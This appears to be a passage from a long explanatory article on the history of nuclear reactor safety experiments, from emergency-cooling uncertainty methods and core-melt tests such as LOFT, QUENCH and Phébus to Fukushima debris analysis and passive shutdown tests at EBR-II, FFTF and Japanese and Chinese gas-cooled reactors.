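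### The 1988 rule

By the late 1980s, LOFT, the 2D/3D Program and other tests had given the NRC enough evidence to relax its emergency cooling rule, which it revised in October 1988. The limits on temperature and oxidation stayed, but owners no longer had to use the pessimistic assumptions of Appendix K. They could instead make a realistic calculation, provided they estimated its uncertainty and showed a high probability, in practice 95 percent, that the plant would stay within the limits. Engineers call this approach best estimate plus uncertainty.

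In 1989 the NRC published a worked method called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty. It adds up the uncertainty from three sources: the accuracy of the code and the experiments, the effect of scale, and the state of the reactor when the accident begins. If the tests do not cover the plant's conditions, the analysts add a further allowance.

Many later analyses use a statistical method developed by GRS, a German safety organisation. Analysts give each uncertain quantity a range, choose values for all of them at random, and run the code many times. The chance that a single run falls below the temperature that 95 percent of all possible runs would stay under is 0.95. The chance that n runs all do is

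0.95ⁿ

which falls below 5 percent when n reaches 59. So the hottest of 59 runs exceeds that temperature with at least 95 percent confidence, whether there are five uncertain quantities or fifty.

But the runs vary only the quantities the analysts have listed, over the ranges they have chosen. For example, if a code models the emergency water as spreading evenly round the vessel, no choice of friction factor will make the simulated water run down one side.

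### Does accuracy depend on size?

Experts still disagree about how to allow for scale in these calculations. One method, UMAE, collects the errors in a code's calculations for facilities of different sizes. If the errors look random and show no trend with size, analysts assume that the same kind of errors will occur in calculations for a power station. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reports that the accuracy of codes may not depend on the scale of the experiment, which gives this assumption some support.

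The same publication also questions whether some closure laws hold at other sizes, and warns that even a code validated against every available experiment is not guaranteed to be accurate for a power plant. The absence of a trend between 1/712 and 1/48 of a plant's volume is useful evidence, but the one-sided flow at UPTF appeared in a vessel much wider than those facilities had. The agency's specialists also report a lack of information on how the flow pattern depends on channel size. Glaeser and Rohatgi argue that a formula for falling water and rising steam, and any code that relies on it, can be applied at another size only if the flow pattern stays the same, and the evidence from UPTF supports them. Accuracy may well be independent of size while the flow pattern stays the same, but this condition has to be checked, which required a full-size vessel for the downcomer.

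### Small modular reactors

The problem has returned with small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build largely in factories. Many water-cooled designs put the steam generator inside the reactor vessel and rely on natural circulation, in which hot water rises from the core and cooler water sinks to replace it. The difference in size is smaller than before, since NuScale's original American design produced 50 megawatts of electricity from about 160 megawatts of heat, only about three times as much heat as LOFT. Even so, Bhowmik and colleagues consider full-scale nuclear accident tests neither feasible nor safe for these reactors. Developers have instead built electrically heated models, including one by NuScale with 56 heater rods.

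Without pumps, small distortions matter more. Setting the buoyancy of the hot water equal to the resistance of the circuit gives its speed as

u³ = 2gβLQ / (ρcAF)

where L is the height between the middle of the heater and the middle of the cooler, Q is the power, A is the area of the channel, F is the total resistance of the circuit, and ρ and c are the density and heat capacity of the water. A full-height model with the right power for its area should have the right speed, but only if its resistance is right too. Narrow pipes resist the flow more strongly. If the resistance doubles, the water slows by about 21 percent, and its temperature rises 26 percent more as it passes through the core. Designers can easily add resistance with a plate that has a small hole in it, but they cannot easily remove it. They also have to use pipes in the sizes that manufacturers sell.

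The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency recommends full-height models for testing systems that work by buoyancy, with a floor area large enough to avoid distorting the results. Some developers have chosen a shorter, wider model, which is cheaper and gives the water more room to move sideways. The reduced height speeds up natural circulation, so events in a half-height model take about 70 percent of the time they would take in the plant. Processes that do not depend on height, such as the conduction of heat through a fuel rod of normal thickness, still take as long as they would in the plant, so the model does not reproduce their timing relative to the circulation.

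## Core-melt experiments without a reactor meltdown

The cooling tests described so far concern accidents in which emergency water reaches the core in time. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the water came too late, and about half the core melted or broke apart. Regulators then needed to know how a core collapses, how much hydrogen it produces as it does, and how much of its radioactive material gets out. Researchers could not melt a whole core to find out, so they melted short bundles of rods and batches of artificial core material.

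### Three ways to melt fuel

In the most realistic method, experimenters put a bundle of fuel rods inside a working reactor. The surrounding core, called the driver core, has its own cooling and supplies the neutrons that heat the bundle, while an insulated shroud confines the damage. The bundle contains real fission products, so experimenters can follow them as they escape. But most bundles have only a few dozen rods, often about a metre long, and the wreckage is so radioactive that examining it can take years.

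Experiments with electric heating are easier to repeat. In the CORA rig at Karlsruhe in Germany, a tungsten rod six millimetres thick ran through ring-shaped uranium oxide pellets inside ordinary zirconium alloy cladding. Hagen, Hofmann and colleagues (1996), in *Comparison of the Quench Experiments CORA-12, CORA-13, CORA-17*, explain that the designers included every material found in a fuel assembly so that all of them could react with one another. A later Karlsruhe rig, QUENCH, has zirconium oxide pellets instead of uranium oxide. Neither rig contained fission products, so neither could show what escapes from fuel or how years of service change it. The tungsten also supplies the heat, so material that flows away from it is no longer heated, whereas melted reactor fuel keeps producing decay heat as it moves.

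The third method uses no rods. Researchers melt a mixture of uranium oxide, zirconium and steel in a furnace and bring it into contact with steel, concrete or water. This lets them study what the melt does after it leaves the core, but they have to choose its composition and temperature themselves, and they need electric heating to imitate the decay heat.

### LOFT's last experiment

LP-FP-2, the last experiment at LOFT, used the first method with an unusually large bundle of 100 fuel rods and 11 control rods. *Postirradiation Examination Data and Analyses for OECD LOFT Fission Product Experiment LP-FP-2* (Jensen, Akers and Pregger, 1989) dates the test to 9 July 1985. The OECD NEA database page *CSNI0013 LOFT/LP-FP-2* (1989) gives 7 March, but it also lists a prediction of the test dated June 1985, so July is more likely.

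Peak temperatures in the bundle stayed above 2,100 kelvins (about 1,830°C) for roughly four and a half minutes. In places they passed 2,850°C, the melting point of uranium oxide. The operators then refilled the bundle with water from the bottom in about 13 seconds. The upper two-thirds of the bundle heated up rapidly instead of cooling. About five kilograms of steam a second rushed upwards, carrying bits of fuel and melt with it, and the steel plate at the top of the bundle melted.

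The operators had closed off one collecting tank just before the flooding. It held about 205 grams of hydrogen produced before the flooding, and the cooling circuit held about 819 grams, plus or minus 364, produced afterwards. But Jensen and colleagues also estimated the total by cutting up the bundle and measuring how much metal had oxidised, and got 1,025 grams, almost exactly the sum of the two. They also point out that too little steam had passed through the bundle before the flooding to account for all the oxidation they found.

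The cut sections showed the order in which the materials had melted. The silver-indium-cadmium alloy in the control rods escaped early. Silver dissolves zirconium at around 1,130°C, so the cladding began to liquefy about 600 degrees below its own melting point. This metal ran down and froze near the bottom. A mass of uranium and zirconium oxides higher up had been a molten pool inside a solid crust, and above it lay a heap of pellets that had lost their cladding. About 15 percent of the fuel and 63 percent of the zirconium alloy had liquefied.

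### Why water can make a hot core hotter

Before flooding, an overheated core is usually short of steam, which limits how fast its cladding can oxidise; flooding removes that limit. *In-Vessel Zircaloy Oxidation/Hydrogen Generation Behavior During Severe Accidents* (Cronenberg, 1990) gives the heat of the reaction as 6,700 joules per gram of zirconium. A gram of steam can oxidise about 2.5 grams of zirconium, releasing about 17 kilojoules, whereas boiling a gram of water absorbs only about 2 kilojoules. The fuel can therefore gain more heat than the water removes if even a modest share of the new steam reacts.

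What normally slows the reaction is the oxide it leaves behind. The 1973 cooling rule was based on a law in which w², the square of the amount of metal consumed, grows in proportion to time. The rate is therefore

dw/dt = (A / 2w) e^(−Q/RT)

so the thicker the oxide, the slower the reaction. Anything that strips the oxide away or exposes fresh metal speeds it up again, and the resulting heat speeds it up further.

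Three of the CORA tests ended with flooding, in which a cylinder of water rose around the bundle. All three bundles first became hotter and gave off a burst of hydrogen. Two matching bundles that cooled without water had no such peak, so flooding was clearly the cause. CORA-13, which the experimenters flooded at its hottest, responded immediately, and *Ergebnisse des SFD-Experiments CORA-13* attributes 48 percent of its hydrogen to the flooding. In CORA-12 they let the bundle cool by more than 100 degrees first, and the temperature started to climb only about 50 seconds after flooding began. CORA-17, which contained boron carbide from the control rods of a boiling water reactor, reacted most strongly. Hagen and colleagues report a similar rise in LP-FP-2 and in a test at the Power Burst Facility in Idaho.

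They suspected that the sudden cooling cracked the oxide and let steam through to the metal, but said they did not know the mechanism in detail. The QUENCH programme, which began in 1997, largely ruled this out. Stuckert, Große and Steinbrück (2019), in *25 years QUENCH program*, conclude that oxidation inside the cracks accounts for only a few percent of the hydrogen. The main source is molten metal that has escaped from the cladding and meets the steam with no oxide to protect it. Six of the QUENCH tests show how widely the results vary.

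| Test | Conditions | Temperature when cooling began | Hydrogen before cooling | Hydrogen during cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUENCH-17 | Hottest cladding already fully oxidised | 1,530°C | 110 g | 1 g |
| QUENCH-06 | Thick oxide layer | 1,790°C | 32 g | 4 g |
| QUENCH-02 | No preliminary oxidation; melting | 2,130°C | 20 g | 140 g |
| QUENCH-11 | Slow flooding after a shortage of steam; melting | 1,770°C | 9 g | 132 g |
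| QUENCH-18 | Air in the bundle; silver alloy control rods; melting | 1,730°C | 56 g | 238 g |
| QUENCH-09 | Boron carbide control rod; cooled with steam | 1,830°C | 60 g | 400 g |

According to *Experimental program QUENCH at KIT on core degradation during reflooding*, flooding caused a temporary rise in temperature in seven of the first 17 tests. Without control rod material, the threshold for this rise was usually between about 1,830 and 1,930°C. With control rod material, the rise could start at lower temperatures. Slow flooding, an earlier shortage of steam and contact with air each made the outcome worse. Flooding is still the main way to end a core-melt accident, since nothing else will remove the decay heat, but these results favour flooding early and with plenty of water.

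The QUENCH-19 bundle had cladding of iron, chromium and aluminium instead of zirconium alloy. It produced 9 grams of hydrogen, compared with 48 grams from a zirconium bundle heated the same way, though some of the new cladding still melted.

### A prediction that failed

In the 1980s the American nuclear industry argued that melting would itself limit how much hydrogen formed. In a boiling water reactor, each fuel assembly stands in its own zirconium alloy box. The industry's safety programme assumed that melting cladding would run down and plug the box, diverting steam to the neighbouring assemblies and stopping the zirconium-steam reaction in the damaged one. Its computer program therefore generally predicted that less than a quarter of the zirconium would oxidise.

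Four tests at the Power Burst Facility between 1982 and 1985 provided evidence against the idea that hydrogen production stops once the cladding begins to dissolve the fuel. Each test destroyed a bundle with 32 rod positions by letting the water boil away while the reactor heated the bundle. In the first, water flowed in at 16 grams a second, and about 75 percent of the zirconium in the bundle oxidised. In the other three, the flow was mostly about 0.6 grams a second, and 26 to 38 percent oxidised. In two of these three, at least 85 percent of the hydrogen was produced after the cladding had begun to dissolve the fuel.

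Cronenberg, Miller and Osetek (1987), in *An Assessment of Hydrogen Generation for the PBF Severe Fuel Damage*, calculated that melt would have to block more than 98 percent of the channel to divert the steam. The bundles were only partly blocked, and even in LP-FP-2 the worst blockage covered no more than 86 percent. Because these bundles had no boiling water reactor boxes, Cronenberg and colleagues did not rule out a complete blockage. A later test at Sandia National Laboratories included a piece of such a box, and melt from the control blade destroyed all but the lowest tenth of it.

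### Phébus FP

Hydrogen threatens the containment building, and if the building fails, the fission products that escape harm people. Phébus FP, an international programme at Cadarache in southern France, tracked these products from the melting fuel into a model of the containment. Belpomo (2005) gives its scale as 1 to 5,000 relative to a French 900-megawatt plant.

The experimenters placed a one-metre-long fuel bundle in the middle of the Phébus reactor and ran the reactor for about eight days to build up short-lived fission products such as iodine-131. They then drained the bundle, blew steam through it and raised the power until the fuel collapsed, which took about five hours. The steam carried the released material through pipes at 700°C, then through a cooler tube that represented a steam generator, and finally into a small containment vessel with a pool of water at the bottom. Decontaminating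 the circuits and replacing some of their parts took about two years between tests.

The partners planned six tests and carried out five (Jones, Zeyen and Sangiorgi, *Consolidated Interpretation Report*, 2015). FPT0 used fresh fuel in 1993, and FPT1 used fuel from a working reactor in 1996. FPT4 started from a ready-made bed of broken fuel in 1998. FPT2 took place in 2000, and FPT3, in 2004, used a control rod of boron carbide instead of silver alloy.

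*Late phase fuel degradation in the Phebus FP tests* (Barrachin, de Luze and colleagues, 2013) reports that the fuel rods in every bundle test lost their shape at about 2,200°C, give or take 200 degrees. That is about 650 degrees below the melting point of uranium oxide and far below what analysts had expected, so a core would collapse earlier in an accident than their models had calculated.

The behaviour of iodine was a bigger surprise. It matters because the thyroid gland collects it, and because iodine gas is harder to remove from air than iodine carried on particles, which settle. Girault, Dickinson and colleagues (2006), in *Iodine behaviour under LWR accident conditions*, list three results from the first two tests that nobody had predicted:

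- A small but significant amount of volatile iodine appeared in the containment vessel while the fuel was still breaking up.
- Silver from the control rod reached the pool and bound the iodine there as silver iodide, which does not dissolve, so little iodine escaped from the water.
- Iodine reacted with painted surfaces and formed large quantities of volatile organic compounds.

The silver result was reassuring, but the effect depended on having more silver than iodine in the water, and a plant with boron carbide control rods would not have this protection. The other two results meant that more iodine could stay in the air than the models had predicted.

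Computer codes that treated the containment as a single well-mixed room did better, predicting quite well how fast particles would settle out of the air. A code also reproduced the hydrogen production well, according to *Analysis of the Phebus FPT-0, FPT-1 and FPT-2 experiments*, though analysts made those calculations after the tests. But calculations for the steam generator tube predicted about twice as many particles on its walls as the experimenters found, perhaps because the flow picked some of them up again.

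### Finding an effect and explaining it

Clement (2013), in *The objectives of the Phebus FP experimental programme and main findings*, defends large integral tests because adding up the results of separate-effects tests gives the right answer only if the processes combine in a simple way and nobody has left out an important one. Silver is an example. It starts in a control rod, travels through the pipes with the steam, and meets the iodine in a pool at the far end. An experiment on iodine in water would have found silver's effect only if someone had already thought of adding it.

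The drawback of these tests is that many processes happen at once, so their effects are hard to separate. Fichot, a specialist at IRSN, accepts the low collapse temperature but asks what causes it. Molten cladding dissolves fuel, extra oxygen can lower the melting point of uranium oxide, and steel may contribute, but all of these change together from one Phébus test to the next. Girault and colleagues likewise had no clear explanation for the early volatile iodine, only two likely ones. Clement concedes that integral tests often cannot determine the values a model needs, so IRSN and its partners, who now knew which effects to isolate, began new separate-effects tests.

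An integral test also contains only what its designers put into it. A vessel with the same shape but one five-thousandth of the volume has about 17 times as much wall for each litre of air, which would greatly exaggerate reactions with paint. Designers must therefore choose the painted area separately, and how well the result represents a real reactor depends on that choice.

### Molten core on steel, concrete and water

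If a melted core cannot be cooled in place, it falls to the bottom of the reactor vessel. Researchers have put molten core material against vessel steel to measure how heat spreads through a deep pool and whether the melt attacks the metal chemically. Because large quantities of real core material are hard to handle, some experiments use substitutes such as molten salt. *Getting to the core of the problem*, in Nuclear Engineering International, describes a project that included small tests to estimate the errors that unrealistic materials and conditions introduce.

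The concrete below the vessel breaks down when heated and gives off steam and carbon dioxide. These gases bubble through the melt and react with any metal left in it, making more hydrogen. Experimenters measure how quickly the melt eats downwards and sideways, and whether water poured on top can cool it through the crust that forms. The size of the experiment also matters, because in a narrow test pit the crust can stick to the walls and stay suspended above the melt, which probably couldn't happen across a room several metres wide.

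Melt that falls into water may cause a steam explosion like the one that destroyed the SPERT core. Researchers study this by pouring melt into tanks of water and measuring how finely it breaks up. They sometimes add a pressure pulse to try to set off an explosion. *Nuclear Power Reactor Core Melt Accidents* (Jacquemain, 2015) lists the behaviour of melt once it has left the core among the questions that still need more work.

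### Opening the core at Three Mile Island

The damaged core at Three Mile Island gave researchers their first chance to compare small test bundles with a full-size reactor. Workers who opened it found the same layers as in LP-FP-2: loose broken fuel on top, a once-molten mass enclosed in a crust below that, and intact stubs of fuel rods underneath. About 20 tonnes of melt had also flowed to the bottom of the reactor vessel, but the vessel did not fail.

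Cronenberg estimates that the accident produced about 460 kilograms of hydrogen, from some 45 percent of the cladding. About 270 kilograms of it burned in the containment building and raised the pressure by nearly two atmospheres, which the large, strong building withstood. Nearly three hours into the accident, the operators had briefly restarted a main pump and pushed water into the overheated core. *Hydrogen generation behavior in the LOFT FP-2 and other experiments* finds that this accident, too, produced significant hydrogen when water returned to the core.

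The bundle tests were a good guide to how a core breaks up, the order in which its materials melt, and the danger of late flooding. They were less useful for the stage after a large mass has formed. Cronenberg warns that steam may be unable to reach the inside of a solid block several metres across, like the one that formed at Three Mile Island, so oxidation may not continue at that stage as it did in the small bundles.

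### Fukushima, one gram at a time

Three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, leaving about 880 tonnes of debris. By October 2026 the plant's owner, TEPCO, had recovered about 0.9 grams, roughly a billionth of the total, in two samples from beneath the vessel of Unit 2.

JAEA and TEPCO's *Analysis results of the first fuel debris sample* (2025) covers the larger of the two samples, at 0.693 grams. The sample consists of uranium and zirconium oxides finely mixed with iron, chromium and nickel, in about the proportions expected if molten fuel had picked up the steel structures at the bottom of the core as it flowed down. Its mix of uranium isotopes is close to the average for the whole core, which suggests that fuel from a wide area had mixed. The analysts tentatively infer from the crystals that the material melted above about 1,900°C and finished solidifying at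 around 1,350°C. This estimate is compatible with the collapse temperature found at Phébus but too imprecise to test it. They also saw iron-rich oxides between the grains, as others had in debris from Three Mile Island. The sample is full of holes and breaks easily, according to a summary by Japan's economy ministry (METI), *Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi NPS* (2025).

The large-scale damage at Fukushima Daiichi differs between reactors and from the damage at Three Mile Island. In April 2026 TEPCO lowered instruments into the Unit 2 vessel and measured 4.7 sieverts an hour, a dose rate that would kill a person within a couple of hours. The company concluded that some of the debris is still inside (China Daily, 2026). In March, TEPCO flew small drones into Unit 3 and used their pictures to build a three-dimensional map, which shows a hole up to three metres across in the bottom of the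 vessel (Xinhua, *日本福岛核事故反应堆压力容器底部存在约3米大洞*, 2026). Akira Ono, who heads the clean-up, said the fuel had probably melted through the 14 centimetres of steel, but that this still needs confirmation (Kommersant, *В корпусе третьего реактора «Фукусимы-1» обнаружили трехметровую прожженную дыру*, 2026).

The melted Fukushima reactors were boiling water reactors, which contain more zirconium and steel than the pressurised water reactors that most of the bundle tests imitated. Fichot raises the possibility that the extra steel may change how a core collapses, and debris from Fukushima could show whether it does. TEPCO began surveying Unit 2 with a robotic arm on 2 October 2026 and hopes to collect several more grams of debris in 2027, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). Large-scale removal from Unit 3 will not start before the 2037 financial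 year.

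## Shutdown without control rods: EBR-II and later whole-plant tests

Researchers melted fuel in small bundles because they could not destroy a whole core. But in some accidents, engineers expect from the physics that a reactor will shut itself down unharmed, so they can test those accidents on a complete plant. Argonne National Laboratory ran two such tests on 3 April 1986, 23 days before the Chernobyl accident, at EBR-II (Experimental Breeder Reactor II), a small power plant in Idaho. With the reactor at full power, the operators switched off its coolant pumps in the first test and cut off its means of getting rid of heat in the second. Both times they left the control rods where they were, and the chain reaction died down by itself. According to *Decay Heat Removal and Dynamic Plant Testing at EBR-II* (Singer, Planchon and colleagues, 1985), people had thought only a few years earlier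 that such accidents would wreck the core.

### A small core in a pool of sodium

EBR-II was a fast reactor, which has no moderator and runs on fast neutrons. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which carries heat well and boils at about 880°C, so it stays liquid without high pressure. The core, the main pumps and a heat exchanger sat in a tank holding 340 cubic metres of sodium. Sodium entered the core at 371°C and left at 473°C. The heat exchanger passed the heat to a second sodium circuit, which made steam for a turbine.

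If the pumps slow down, the sodium spends longer in the core and gets hotter. The fuel, steel and sodium expand and become less dense, so more neutrons escape from the core before they can cause fission. This lowers reactivity, which reduces power. The fuelled part of EBR-II's core was only 34 centimetres tall, so neutrons could escape easily.

Chang, Mohr and colleagues (1987), in *Plant Inherent Control Testing in EBR-II*, describe the feedback with one equation:

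δρ = A δP + B δ(P/F) + C δT

P is the power and F the sodium flow, both as fractions of their normal values, and T is the temperature of the sodium entering the core. A, B and C are all negative. The first term mostly reflects how much hotter the fuel is than the sodium, and the second reflects how much the sodium heats up as it passes through the core.

Suppose the pumps stop, the rods do not move and T stays the same. When the reactor settles, δρ is zero and the power is close to zero, so

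P/F ≈ 1 + A/B

In EBR-II, A/B was between 0.1 and 0.25. The sodium should therefore end up heating by only 10 to 25 percent more than its normal 102 degrees, even with the pumps off.

This depends on the fuel. EBR-II's pins were a uranium alloy 3.3 millimetres thick, with sodium filling the gap between fuel and cladding. Metal conducts heat well, so the fuel ran not much hotter than its coolant and stored little heat. Uranium oxide conducts heat poorly and runs much hotter. When the power drops, oxide fuel cools a lot, which adds reactivity through the Doppler effect. The sodium has to get hot enough to cancel that increase too. If A were twice B, the sodium would settle at three times its normal temperature rise, or more than 300 degrees.

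The equation gives the temperature at which the reactor settles but not the peak it reaches first. Delayed neutrons limit how fast the power can fall, so if the flow drops faster than the power, the sodium gets hotter than the settling temperature before it cools. Pumps that take longer to stop lower this peak.

### Two years of smaller tests

With the pumps off, only natural circulation moves the sodium. The main pumps produced a pressure equal to that of a column of sodium about 60 metres high. A temperature difference of 100 degrees over the few metres between the core and the heat exchanger produces roughly one four-hundredth of that pressure. Resistance grows roughly with the square of the flow, so natural circulation could supply at most a twentieth of the normal flow.

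Argonne had been studying this since 1974. In one early test, the operators stopped the last pump shortly after a normal shutdown, but had to end the test early because thermometer readings at the core outlet passed their limit. They repeated the test in June 1984 with better instruments, and the sodium inside an instrumented fuel assembly peaked at 520°C. In *Experimental and Analytical Study of Loss-of-Flow Transients in EBR-II*, Chang, Mohr and colleagues (1985) found that the calculations matched the measurements well up to the peak but afterwards predicted too much flow and too low a temperature. They varied several assumptions but could not explain the error.

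The 1984 series also included a complete loss of pumping from full power, but with a scram. *The Experimental Breeder Reactor II Inherent Shutdown and Heat Removal Tests* (Planchon, Singer and colleagues, 1985) describes how the team ordered the tests by severity. The team predicted each result, with upper and lower bounds, and compared the prediction with the actual result before deciding whether to continue. In other tests, the operators changed the sodium flow or inlet temperature slightly and let the power respond, to determine the feedback terms one at a time.

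Operators ran the first loss-of-flow tests without a scram in May 1985, at 16.7 percent power. They had also reduced the flow to 19 percent, so the sodium still heated up by nearly its normal amount. *Loss-of-flow-without-scram tests in Experimental Breeder Reactor-II* reports that the selected measurements agreed well with the predictions. Thirteen more tests followed. The table gives some of the predictions for the hottest cladding, with allowance for uncertainty.

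| Test | Starting power | Time for pumps to stop | Highest predicted cladding temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27–32 (May 1985) | 16.7% | 19–85 seconds | 613–679°C |
| 39 | 100% | 300 seconds | 672°C |
| 43 | 70% | 95 seconds | 713°C |
| 44 | 90% | 95 seconds | 774°C |
| 45 | 100% | 95 seconds | 802°C |

The last two were a problem because they would briefly heat the cladding above the plant's limit of 715°C, the temperature at which uranium fuel and steel cladding begin to melt into each other where they touch. This reaction takes time, so Argonne heated fuel in furnaces to find out how long it lasted at each temperature. It then deliberately overheated one assembly in the reactor until the cladding failed. A breach opened above the fuel and released some gas but caused no further harm, and the result showed that the new time limits were conservative.

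### Safeguards held in reserve

EBR-II could still scram during its loss-of-flow tests "without scram". According to *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987), the crew bypassed the trips that would have reacted to the falling flow and installed another that would scram the reactor if the temperature measured in the instrumented assembly rose too high. For the riskier tests, a computer also compared pump speed with the planned curve and would have dropped a control rod if the pumps slowed too fast.

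The team had concluded that the worst thing that could go wrong partway through the test was a control rod moving in the direction that adds reactivity. A single rod could easily add more reactivity than the expanding core removed, and at low power and low flow the usual protection would have acted too late. The operators therefore cut the electricity to the motors that move the rods, though a scram would still have worked.

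The engineers also kept each pump connected to its motor-generator set, a heavy rotating machine, so that the pumps took about 95 seconds to stop instead of about a minute. The mild outcome was therefore partly due to the engineers' preparations as well as the reactor's own properties.

### The two tests of 3 April 1986

In the first test, the reactor was producing 60 megawatts of heat when the operators cut power to the main pumps and the secondary pump, as a blackout would. The core temperature rose sharply, peaked after about 90 seconds and then fell as the chain reaction died away. The sodium temperature in the instrumented assembly stayed close to the prediction. In a later calculation with the system code RELAP5-3D, the sodium peaked at about 680°C, some 200 degrees below boiling, and the fuel at about 690°C. Argonne found no damage to the core or the plant.

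One small pump ran on a battery throughout, as it would in a real blackout, and kept the flow at about 4 percent. *Passive Safety Testing at the Fast Flux Test Facility* (Wootan, Omberg and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that the sodium would have been about 28 degrees hotter without this pump. In Test 39 in the table, the small pump was off too, but the main pumps took 300 seconds to stop.

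For the second test, the operators left the main pumps running and stopped the secondary circuit, so the heat had nowhere to go but the pool. They also blocked the emergency coolers from opening. *Predicted and measured response of the EBR-II plant* records that the secondary flow fell below 1 percent in about three minutes. The equation predicts the result almost by itself. With F at 1 and the power falling to zero, the inlet temperature must rise by

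δT = (A + B) / C

A and B together came to about 30 cents of reactivity and C to about 0.7 cents per degree, which gives a calculated temperature rise of 42 degrees. The measured rise was about 45. Warming a pool of that size by that much takes nearly five minutes of full-power heat, so the changes were slow. The sodium leaving the core cooled from the start, and the ordinary scrams, which the crew had left switched on for this test, were not triggered.

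Planchon and colleagues concluded that a new plant's passive shutdown could be tested with small disturbances and simple calculations, because these had been a reliable guide to the full-power accidents at EBR-II. Critics had objected that nobody could prove passive shutdown by experiment without risking damage to the reactor. The mild SPERT tests had also been a good guide to the power, until molten metal met water and the core exploded. EBR-II differed because thermal expansion changes smoothly and the engineers knew which thresholds lay ahead. They had measured the nearest one and stayed well below the next, sodium boiling.

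Other groups have since tested their codes against the same data. *EBR-II SHRT-17 and SHRT-45R Benchmark Analyses* describes a benchmark that the IAEA ran from 2012 to 2016, and reported in 2017, on the most severe loss-of-flow tests with and without a scram. Participants from eleven countries first calculated the tests without seeing the results, and some predicted too much flow. Argonne's own *SAS4A/SASSYS-1 Validation with EBR-II Tests Performed During the SHRT Testing Program* found good agreement between calculated and measured flow, power and temperature.

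### Oxide fuel at Rapsodie and FFTF

French engineers had run a similar test earlier, at lower power. In 1983 they stopped the pumps of Rapsodie, a sodium-cooled reactor with oxide fuel, while it was running at 21 megawatts, about half its full power. The reactor shut itself down. But Rapsodie's fuel was so rich in uranium-235 that it had almost no Doppler effect, and the main difficulty with oxide fuel therefore did not arise.

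The Fast Flux Test Facility (FFTF) in Washington State was much larger, at 400 megawatts, and burned a mixture of uranium and plutonium oxides. To supplement thermal expansion, its engineers put nine gas expansion modules around the core. Each module is a pipe sealed at the top, open at the bottom and partly filled with gas. While the pumps run, their pressure pushes sodium up the pipe past the core, and the sodium scatters escaping neutrons back in. When the pumps stop, the gas pushes the sodium back down, without anything having to detect the failure or send a signal, and the neutrons escape.

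In July 1986, operators at the Fast Flux Test Facility raised the power in steps from 10 to 50 percent, switching off the main pumps at each step without a scram. *Passive Safety Testing at the Fast Flux Test Facility* (Lucoff, 1987) gives a peak of about 493°C at the assembly outlet when small back-up motors maintained 9 percent of the flow. With natural circulation alone, starting from 200 megawatts, the peak was about 510°C. A code that treated the core as a single channel had predicted too high a temperature. A six-channel model, run after the test, came within 22 degrees but put the peak about 40 seconds late.

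The nine modules removed up to 1.6 dollars of reactivity, about five times EBR-II's entire feedback between zero and full power. Lucoff concedes that this "overwhelms" the effects of thermal expansion, and wanted further tests without the modules. FFTF therefore showed that the modules work in a large oxide core, but not that such a core would shut down safely without them. Analysts still use the data. *SAS4A/SASSYS-1 Validation with FFTF Tests* (Thomas, Sumner and Moisseytsev, 2025) checks a current safety code against the thirteen loss-of-flow tests.

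### Helium-cooled reactors in Japan and China

Some later tests used a different kind of reactor, moderated by graphite and cooled by helium. Its fuel consists of tiny coated grains that retain their fission products up to about 1,600°C. The graphite core is heavy relative to the heat it produces, so it warms slowly, and decay heat can escape through the vessel wall even when no coolant is flowing.

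Japan's High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor (HTTR) produces 30 megawatts. Its operators stopped all the helium circulators at 9 megawatts in 2010 and again in 2022, the second time with the vessel's cooling system also off. In *Achievement of Safety Demonstration Tests Using HTTR*, Nagasumi, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) report the final test, on 27 and 28 March 2024, when the circulators were stopped at full power. Before the test, helium was leaving the core at roughly 850°C. According to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, the power fell almost to zero within 15 minutes, and the fuel stayed below its limit throughout.

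About 14 hours later, the power came back for a while. The core had cooled, which returned some reactivity, and xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, was decaying. The rise in power warmed the core, which stopped the rise. EBR-II's equation also implies that the power stays near zero only as long as the sodium stays hot. After a passive shutdown, somebody therefore still has to insert the rods eventually, though perhaps not for a long time.

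China tested a larger plant, the HTR-PM in Shandong, whose two reactors hold their fuel in a bed of graphite balls. On 13 August and 1 September 2023, engineers cut the power supply to one reactor and then the other, each running at 200 megawatts. Each reactor is rated at 250 megawatts, although IFLScience's *China has created the first ever meltdown proof nuclear reactor* calls 200 full power. GRS reports that the helium blowers and feedwater pumps stopped and both reactors cooled down naturally. The American Nuclear Society's *Chinese pebble-bed reactor passes “meltdown” test* says the tests were meant to show whether decay heat could escape passively, so they are stronger evidence about cooling than about shutdown without rods.

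| Reactor | Year | Fuel and coolant | Starting power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapsodie | 1983 | Oxide, sodium | 21 MW | Shut down by feedback |
| EBR-II, loss of flow | 1986 | Metal, sodium | 60 MW | Sodium peaked at about 680°C |
| EBR-II, loss of heat sink | 1986 | Metal, sodium | 60 MW | Core inlet rose by about 45 degrees |
| FFTF | 1986 | Oxide, sodium | 200 MW | Outlet peaked at about 510°C |
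| HTR-PM | 2023 | Coated grains, helium | 200 MW | Cooled naturally |
| HTTR | 2024 | Coated grains, helium | 30 MW | Fuel stayed below 1,600°C |

Nobody should read the Chinese result as a promise for reactors of any size. If a cylinder of radius R produces q watts of heat per cubic metre, and the heat can leave only by conduction through its side, its centre is hotter than its edge by

ΔT = qR² / (4k)

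once temperatures are steady, where k is the conductivity. Doubling the radius makes the difference four times as large. The HTR-PM works because its power density is, by Power Magazine's account, only about one-thirtieth of a pressurised water reactor's, and because the designers built two small reactors instead of one big one. A water reactor that lost all its coolant would melt long before its heat could leave this way.

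The HTTR project continues. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Loss of Forced Coolant (LOFC) joint project extended to 2027* says the project's data will help check the codes used in licensing.

### Larger cores, faster accidents and boiling sodium

In a small core most of the sodium is near an edge, so more neutrons escape when it heats up and thins out. In the middle of a large core, they mostly hit more fuel. Thinner sodium also slows neutrons less, and faster neutrons cause more new ones. Hot sodium can therefore raise the reactivity of a large core, and boiling sodium can raise it a great deal. Planchon and colleagues argued that metal fuel gives a favourable overall balance of reactivity effects in reactors of every size. They may well be right, but their claim about large cores rests on calculation and was not tested at EBR-II.

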